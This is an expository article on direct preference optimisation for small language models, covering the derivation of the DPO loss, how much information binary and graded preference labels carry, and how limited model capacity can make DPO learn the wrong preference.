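# Preference optimisation for small language models and the role of feedback granularity

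## Small language models, preference data and direct preference optimisation

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A small language model has few enough parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Developers train these models in stages, and a late stage is often preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is popular for this stage because it needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate model to score responses.

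The benefit of DPO can be slight for small models. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which used a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, reports only marginal gains from DPO once the model had trained well on example answers. Such a result could arise because the model has too little capacity to learn what the preference pairs demonstrate, because the pairs suit the model poorly, or because the labels carry too little information. Each label records which response is better, but not by how much, in what respect or why.

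### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters, as does *VibeThinker-3B* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026). A position paper by NVIDIA researchers, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), counts most models below 10 billion as small. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* instead defines a small model as one that fits in 8 GB of memory after quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. That definition can include models with many more parameters, such as the 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.9 GB that The Decoder describes in *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. A limit of about 3 billion parameters is more useful for questions about training, because compression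 shrinks the file without changing the number of parameters. Many studies also call models with 7 or 8 billion parameters small, but their results may not apply to a model a tenth of that size.

People use small models mostly for practical reasons. At 8 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 1 GB of memory for every billion parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 GB, far more than a consumer device has, as *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) points out. The NVIDIA researchers say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a 360-million-parameter model extracted relations from text in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Local models also work offline and keep inputs off other companies'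 servers, although the same paper warns that logging, telemetry and poor disk security can still compromise privacy. However, small models are less reliable. *Less Is More* lists some that translated the field names of a data format into the output language, or produced well-formed output with the wrong values.

### Capacity is more than parameter count

Capacity is the range of behaviours that a model can represent and learn. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for it. Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, scores 94.3 on AIME26, the 2026 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2. The larger model does better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that rely on factual knowledge, scoring 82.4 to VibeThinker-3B's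 70.2. SmolLM3, which also has 3 billion parameters, scores 41.0 on AIME26, so training makes a considerable difference to what a model of a given size can do.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that reasoning with checkable answers reuses a few procedures, such as search and error correction, which compress into a compact core. Factual knowledge and general competence need many parameters because they must cover many separate facts and unusual cases. The evidence fits the hypothesis but does not settle it. The comparison scores come from other developers' reports and public leaderboards, and VibeThinker-3B started from a base model specialised in code. Qwen3.5-4B also scores higher on GPQA-Diamond (76.2) than the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano (73.0), which size alone would not predict.

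LFM3-1.7B, which Liquid AI released in October 2026, shows a similar split. According to the company's own figures, given in ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*, it scores higher than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B at calling external tools (71.39 against 62.83) but much lower on GPQA-Diamond (63.37 against 80.40).

If the hypothesis holds, small models have the least capacity for the abilities that preference training often requires, because preference pairs often compare open-ended answers that draw on broad knowledge and general competence. VibeThinker-3B does not test this directly, because it was trained to reason using example solutions and reinforcement learning against answer checkers and program tests.

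### From pretraining to preference pairs

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, by maximising the log probability of the text:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Pretraining produces a model that imitates its corpus. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the corpus may contain no examples of following a person's intentions, and that it may contain toxic or false material, which the model also imitates.

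Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example responses to prompts, so the model learns to answer. Preference training then adds comparisons between responses. People often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives as a reason for using such data. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes this sequence for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained for two passes over the SFT data at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 1 × 10⁻⁵, then for one pass of DPO at a rate twenty times smaller, 5 × 10⁻⁷.

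To avoid updating every parameter, developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This mainly saves memory. On the GPT-2-scale model, LoRA did not make training faster.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses. For example, the prompt might be "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" Response A is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, so the same side always faces us." Response B is "The Moon does not rotate, so we only ever see one side. The far side is always dark." An annotator marks A as chosen and B as rejected.

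The annotator may be a person, a larger model or a rule. Jiang and colleagues describe datasets that treat the answer with more upvotes as preferred, and others that assume a larger model writes better responses than a smaller one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeps only the prompts from an existing preference dataset and uses a 235-billion-parameter model to score new responses.

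### The route through a reward model

The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, collect preference labels for them, and train a reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

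A penalty keeps the model near its starting point during this last phase, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure complex and often unstable, since it involves training several models and generating text throughout. However, *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the added computation was still small compared with pretraining.

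### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation needs an assumption about how labels arise, and Rafailov and colleagues take it from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

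P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, which becomes important below.

Next comes the objective of RLHF. Write π for the model in training, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy, and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. For a prompt x and responses y, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

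average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β controls how strongly departures from the reference are penalised.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of

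log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Let Z(x) be its actual sum, and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is

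π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal model makes the better response about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. DPO avoids the need to. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

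r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. What remains for each response is its implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Put the model in training in place of the optimal policy, write y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), and take the negative log probability of the observed label. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

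loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

The difference inside the brackets is the implicit margin. Training needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to two fixed responses, so neither model has to generate text.

One step of the argument is doubtful when the model is small. The exact solution is a minimum over all possible probability distributions, and Rafailov and colleagues say in their appendix that they assume "a general non-parametric policy class". They also prove that, under mild conditions, the implicit form can express any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But this shows only that a suitable policy exists, and a network with a billion parameters may not be able to represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) raises this objection for real language models of any size, arguing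 that when the assumption fails, DPO may not reach the policy that RLHF would choose.

### One pair in numbers

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

gradient = −β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) )

The last bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and small when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. (The derivation in their appendix prints the two rewards in the weight the wrong way round; the main text has it right.)

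The following example uses the Moon pair with illustrative numbers. The reference model assigns log probabilities of −40 to A and −42 to B, and β is 0.1.

| Stage | log P of A (chosen) | log P of B (rejected) | Implicit margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After useful updates | −38 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| After harmful updates | −46 | −38 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

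At the start, the model and its reference are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss for every pair in the dataset is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The model already assigns A a higher probability than B, but this does not affect the loss because DPO measures only the change from the reference. In the second row, the log probability of A has risen by 2 and that of B has fallen by 8, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, and the margin is 1.0.

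With β = 0.5, the same probabilities would give a margin of 5.0 and a weight of about 0.007, so this pair would have almost no further effect on the model. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Gamayun's developers used 5, but their variant of DPO divides each log probability by the length of the response, so values of β from the two versions are not comparable. If A and B each had 40 tokens, the changes of 2 and −8 would shrink to 0.05 and −0.2, and a β of 5 would give a margin of 1.25.

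### Win rates and their judges

A falling loss shows that the model separates the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, but not that it writes better responses. Researchers therefore report win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model's responses beat another model's or a fixed set of reference answers. A large language model usually judges these comparisons, because human judges are slow and expensive.

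Rafailov and colleagues measured DPO this way on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. They also compared GPT-4's judgements with people's and found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In one comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47 per cent of the time with a simple instruction, and 54 per cent with one that also included concision as a criterion. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly two times in three. That is good enough to rank methods whose results differ widely, but a gain of a few points is harder to trust, particularly if the newly trained model also writes longer answers.

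The same paper reports an early result for a model within the 3-billion-parameter limit. On dialogue, DPO improved Pythia-2.8B enough for its responses to beat the preferred responses in the dataset, again with GPT-4 as judge, so small size alone evidently does not rule out a gain.

### Finer kinds of feedback

The binary label is the simplest form of preference data. Feedback granularity is how detailed the feedback is. More granular feedback can record degrees, compare several responses, judge parts of a response, assess criteria separately or include written comments. The table gives an invented annotation of the Moon prompt in each format. The ranking includes an additional response, C: "Because of tidal locking."

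| Format | Annotation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A is better than B | The direction of the preference |
| Rating | A: 5 out of 5. B: 2 out of 5 | The quality gap, and a level for each response |
| Ranking | A, then C, then B | An order among several responses |
| Marked span | In B, "does not rotate" and "always dark" are false | The place of each fault |
| Separate criteria | A: accuracy 5, clarity 4. B: accuracy 1, clarity 5 | The respects in which each response is better |
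| Written critique | "B has the cause wrong. The Moon does rotate, once per orbit. Say so, and drop the claim about darkness." | A reason and a repair |

A comparison can also record the strength of the preference. Graded labels use levels such as "slightly better" and "much better", while soft labels give a probability, such as 0.95, that A is better than B.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, sorts these formats into ordinal feedback (orderings), cardinal feedback (scores) and linguistic feedback (words). It uses "granularity" more narrowly, for the distinction between feedback on a finished output and feedback on the steps that led to it. The survey also describes the drawbacks of each format. Annotators use rating scales inconsistently and drift towards the middle, and ranking becomes tiring as the list grows. A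 written comment helps only if the model can work out what to change, and a small model may be worse at that.

Most of these formats convert easily to pairs. A ranking of three responses yields three pairs, and two ratings yield one pair unless they tie. Developers routinely make this conversion because the standard DPO loss accepts only pairs. Ratings of 5 and 2 then produce the same training example as ratings of 5 and 4, unless the developer changes the loss to use the gap between the ratings.

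## How much a binary preference label tells a model

A binary preference label carries at most 1 bit of information. In general, a label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, and it reaches that maximum when all the values are equally likely. A five-point rating therefore carries up to about 2.32 bits, and rating both responses in a pair gives up to 4.64. Real labels carry less, because annotators make mistakes and use some points on a scale far more than others. If an annotator picks the worse response 10 per cent of the time, the choice carries about 0.53 bits about which response is better, and at 25 per cent it carries about 0.19.

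Errors of this size are realistic. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) gave several annotators the same small set of comparisons and found that they agreed about 67 per cent of the time. If the annotators err independently and at the same rate, this implies an error rate of about 21 per cent, so each label provides roughly a quarter of a bit of information.

A single choice indicates which option is better but carries almost no information about how much better it is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows this with data from a perception experiment. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The second figure is so low because, when the better option is equally likely to come first or second, the first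 option wins half the time whether the gaps are large or small. Response times carried more information about the size of the gap (0.035 bits), because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps. Judging text differs from judging angles, but the symmetry between first and second position limits what a choice reveals in both.

### Close pairs and easy pairs

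Fisher information measures how precisely labels can locate an unknown quantity, here the quality gap Δ = r_A − r_B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins with probability p = σ(Δ). The log probability of the label changes with Δ at a rate of 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins. Fisher information is the average square of that rate:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent labels for the same pair, the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

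| Gap Δ | Chance that A wins | Fisher information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 226 |

When one response is clearly better, annotators choose it nearly every time whether the gap is 4 or 5, so another label adds little information. Labels on a close pair give a more precise estimate of the gap, but any single label is weak evidence of which response is better. At a gap of 0.2, annotators choose the worse response 45 per cent of the time. Xing derives a lower bound of 65 labels for telling a gap of 0.2 from one of −0.2 with at most a 10 per cent chance of error.

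These calculations treat the gap in each pair as a separate unknown. A reward model instead learns how much weight to give to features of the responses, so the information in a label also depends on how much those features differ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, multiply p(1 − p) by a term that grows with this difference. If two responses differ by d in a single feature with weight w, one label has Fisher information d²p(1 − p) about w. When w is 1, the information is zero for identical responses, peaks at 0.44 when the gap is about 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. Labels on near-copies therefore give the model almost no information, even though annotators split evenly. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with a very large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

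One study trained small reward models on text representations from language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models as annotators. Choosing pairs by Fisher information worked better than choosing those with the closest predicted rewards or the largest predicted gap.

A large gap can also produce a nearly even split. Xing writes the log odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where η is a bias towards one option, Δ is the gap, and β measures how well the annotator notices it. If one answer contains a serious error that few people spot, the gap might be 4 and β only 0.1. With no bias, this produces a 60–40 split, the same as a gap of 0.4 with a β of 1. The Fisher information about the gap is also multiplied by β², which reduces it to about 0.0024 per label. More labels of the same kind cannot separate the two cases, because the choices depend only on the product βΔ.

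### What disappears when scores become labels

Two five-point ratings have 25 possible combinations. Converting them to a binary label merges ten combinations into "A is better" and ten into "B is better", and leaves the five ties without a label. The conversion discards the size of the difference between the ratings. It also discards how high they were, so ratings of 5 and 4 produce the same label as ratings of 2 and 1, although neither answer in the second pair is good.

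Ties are common. UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 scores the responses, and *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 17 per cent of its pairs have equal or nearly equal scores. A developer who needs binary labels must either drop these pairs or pick a winner on almost no evidence. If the developer picks a winner, DPO initially gives the near-tie as much weight as an obvious win.

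Developers discard human judgements in the same way. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 marked preferences as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta then merged the top two levels and discarded the pairs in the other two.

Dropping near-ties loses information about which responses are good or bad in absolute terms. Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) with a method that imitates the preferred response when both are good and suppresses the rejected one when both are bad. Leaving out the equally rated pairs lowered its win rates by an average of about 1.5 points in one variant and 3.7 in another. These win rates were based on scores from a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the smaller difference in particular is weak evidence.

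Binary labels can also overstate a preference. With a binary label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Nath and colleagues explain that, in variants of DPO without a reference model, if the data imply that one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, which the language model can approach only by driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

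### Recovering strength from many choices

Enough binary labels can reveal the strength of a preference. If ten annotators compare the same two responses and split 7 to 3, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. This works only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the better response, every pair would split 10 to 0, whatever the size of the gap. Ten labels give a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to 2.2. A hundred labels that split 70 to 30 narrow it to between 0.4 and 1.3.

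A model does not need repeated labels for every pair, because it can share information across pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes the classic Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a separate score for each item, from Bradley–Terry regression, which predicts scores from learned features. Reward models use regression. Suppose ten prompts each have one pair with one label, and one response in each pair contains a similar factual error. If seven of the ten labels favour the accurate response, the model can learn that accuracy adds about 0.85 to a response's score.

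The best argument for binary labels is that a model can learn how strong a preference is by pooling comparisons of similar pairs. This explains why the labels work as well as they do, but it depends heavily on how the model represents responses. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, so each response is preferred either 0 or 100 per cent of the time. All information about strength must therefore come from pooling, which is accurate only if the pairs that the model treats as alike have preferences of similar strength. A model that represents a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose in the same way, as "contains an error", will learn an average of the two strengths. Small models may make coarser distinctions and so pool more pairs that differ, but this is an inference, and none of these papers tests it.

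Pooling labels also combines annotators of differing ability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the share of correct labels depends on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the responses. In the experiment with tilted bars, people's sensitivity to the same gap varied by a factor of six.

Xing gives an example in which such variation reverses a ranking. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. Suppose A beats B and C 52.5 per cent of the time each, and B beats C 62 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives scores of about 0.27 to A, 0.33 to B and 0 to C, because B's clearer win over C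 outweighs its narrow loss to A.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Xing analysed 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The analysis rejected, at the 1 per cent level, the hypothesis that any single set of scores explains the votes. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and combining votes from different people and prompts could cause the same pattern.

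Whitfill and Slocum make the more basic objection that how often people choose a response does not measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Choices split close to 100 to 0 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs similar gaps in score.

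### A trade-off that the labels cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum develop this objection into an impossibility theorem. They assume that a developer has preferences over whole models, and that these preferences satisfy four standard axioms:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** if the first model is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
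- **Continuity:** if one model is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
- **Independence:** mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

Together these axioms mean that a model's value is the average reward of its responses to each prompt, summed over prompts. The dataset may contain any number of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, each correctly labelled with the response the developer prefers. The training algorithm must choose a model from a feasible set. The theorem is that no algorithm using only these labels can choose the best feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

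The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks for the safe dose of a medicine and the other asks why we always see the same side of the Moon. Only two models are feasible. Model 1 gets the dose right and the Moon wrong, and Model 2 does the opposite. Two developers value the correct answers differently:

| Developer | Value of the correct dose | Value of the correct Moon answer | Better model |
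|---|---|---|---|
| Health app | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Astronomy app | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

If two developers want different models but both prefer the correct answer to each prompt, their binary labels will be identical. Any algorithm must then give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them. Further labels would only repeat what the dataset already contains.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an algorithm can still choose well in most cases. In a simplified test by Whitfill and Slocum, DPO favoured the annotator's preferred model 83 per cent of the time. The theorem also depends on the assumption that labels contain no noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 gives near-unanimous choices and a gap of 1 gives a 73–27 split, so repeated labels would distinguish the two developers. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if Whitfill and Slocum are right that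 choice frequencies are a poor measure of importance, or if the data contain too few labels to estimate those frequencies.

It also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Another binary question would settle the example: "Which of these two mistakes would you rather fix?", put to each developer. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They argue that ordinary rating scales do not solve the problem in general, because a response rated 5 is not literally five times as good as one rated 1.

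### Trade-offs when capacity is limited

If a third feasible model answered both prompts correctly, it would suit both developers, and binary labels would be enough to identify it. The problem arises only when a model cannot make every improvement at once. Whitfill and Slocum define the feasible set as the models that the network's weights can represent and that are close enough to the pretrained model. They do not discuss model size, but one can infer from their definition that the problem is worse for small models, which can represent fewer combinations of behaviours.

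Information about which improvements matter most should become more valuable as a model's capacity falls. Suppose there are ten possible improvements, one worth 10 and the others worth 1 each. A model with capacity for all ten gains 19, whether or not the labels show which improvement matters most. If it has capacity for nine, the best selection gains 18 and a random selection gains 17.1 on average, a loss of 5 per cent. If it has capacity for five, the figures are 14 and 9.5, a loss of 32 per cent.

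However, DPO does not select improvements at random. It may favour those that are easiest to learn or most common in the data, and these could be important or trivial. Large models also face trade-offs, because DPO penalises them for moving away from the reference model.

Some evidence suggests that trade-offs occur during training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27 per cent had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell. Mislabelled pairs or poor generalisation could also produce this result. A better test of the inference would be to train models of several sizes on the same pairs, with and without information about importance, and check whether the benefit of that information is smaller for larger models.

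### Why finer labels contain less noise

Liu and colleagues give a different argument for graded labels, based on noise. They call graded labels "ordinal feedback", whereas Whitfill and Slocum use "ordinal" for labels that record only which response is better. Let z be the share of the population that prefers A to B. A binary label is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise. A three-level label adds 0.5 for a tie, and a five-level label might also include 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences. The main assumption is that, for every pair, the label equals z on average. They compare this to the crowd at an English fair whose 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure.

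Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A. The following labels all have an average of 0.8:

| Label | Possible distribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 in 80% of cases, 0 in 20% | 0.16 |
| Three levels | 1 in 60%, 0.5 in 40% | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 1 in 20%, 0.75 in 80% | 0.01 |

The training loss for a label Z is −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ), where Δ is the model's estimate of the gap. For a given Δ, the loss is linear in Z, so only the average of Z affects the expected loss. All three kinds of label would therefore lead to the same model if data were unlimited. When data is limited, the finer labels give the model less noise to fit because they scatter less around the true value.

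Liu and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can fit random noise and appears in bounds on the difference between training and test error. The proof treats a binary label as a random draw based on a graded label, so a graded label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The draw adds randomness but no information, so the complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. The result extends to DPO because the DPO loss has the same form, with the implicit margin in place of Δ.

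The assumption about averages is hard to meet. If annotators drift towards the middle of the scale and choose "slightly better" when 95 per cent of people would prefer A, the labels are biased, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the levels in the instructions, for instance by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer that response. Even accurate labels would measure how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both score close to 1, so this approach does not answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection.

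Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, as reward models. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to assign each pair a probability, then sampled labels of each kind from those probabilities. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. RewardBench is a separate benchmark that includes chat, safety and reasoning.

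| Label | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the differences between label types were about the size of the variation between runs. On RewardBench, graded labels clearly helped, and most of the gain came from adding a tie option. The binary results support the argument about pooling, since a 1-billion-parameter model trained on one noisy label per pair ranked 93 per cent of held-out pairs correctly.

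The experiment favours graded labels in two ways. The simulated labels satisfy the assumption about averages by design. Liu and colleagues also flattened the large model's probabilities to cluster around 0.6 to 0.7, resembling human disagreement. As a result, many binary labels marked the worse response as better. Graded labels would help less if annotators agreed more. Liu and colleagues also measured how well reward models rank responses, not how well a model trained with DPO writes them.

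A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the decisive pairs with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas training only on ties reduced it to chance or below. Ties had a much larger effect on the estimated size of the gaps. Training without them made Gemma extremely overconfident, although it still ranked most pairs correctly. Its average loss against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities was 6.48, compared with the 0.69 it would have scored by rating every pair as equal. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss was 0.60.

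Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to models of any size, so it gives no reason to expect graded labels to help small models most. Graded labels might even help small models less, because a network with fewer parameters has less capacity to memorise noisy labels.

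## Why limited capacity can make DPO learn the wrong preference

DPO's derivation assumes that some setting of the model's parameters can represent the true reward. If the model's capacity is too limited for this, the model is misspecified, and what it learns depends on which pairs the developer compared most often. Random errors in preference labels average out as the dataset grows, but the error from limited capacity remains even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

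### A projection weighted by comparisons

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee describe the problem geometrically. The true reward is a list of m numbers, one for each prompt-response pair. A model with d parameters also gives each pair an implicit reward, but it can produce only a small part of all possible lists because d is far smaller than m.

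For one pair, let p be the true probability that annotators prefer response a to response b, and let q be the probability that follows from the model's implicit rewards. Averaged over unlimited labels, the DPO loss for this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which does not depend on the model. Over the whole dataset, DPO therefore minimises

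sum over pairs of n(a, b) · KL( p(a, b) ‖ q(a, b) )

where n(a, b) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the model can express. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. If it cannot, it must fit some pairs badly, and the loss favours the pairs with the most comparisons. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same weakness, since the best line depends on where most of the points lie.

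### Three responses and one parameter

The paper's main example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is best. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third.

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so the model cannot favour both of them over response 3. For example, θ might control length, with response 1 long and adequate, response 2 short and excellent, and response 3 medium-length and poor.

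The implicit rewards then differ by the following amounts:

| Gap | True value | Value the model can express |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 minus response 3 | 1 | βθ |
| Response 2 minus response 1 | 1 | −2βθ |
| Response 2 minus response 3 | 2 | −βθ |

The first gap requires a positive θ and the other two require a negative one. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets βθ close to 1. The next table illustrates the paper's proposition with β = 10, chosen here to make the arithmetic simple.

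| Comparisons in the data | θ | P(response 1) | P(response 2) | P(response 3) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| Almost all between 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |
| Almost all between 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.017 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.014 |

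In the second row, DPO has made response 2, the best response, the least likely of the three, and the model is worse than before training. The labels were correct, since response 1 is better than response 3, but this model can only learn to prefer response 1 over response 3 by making response 2 less likely. It has learned to favour longer answers.

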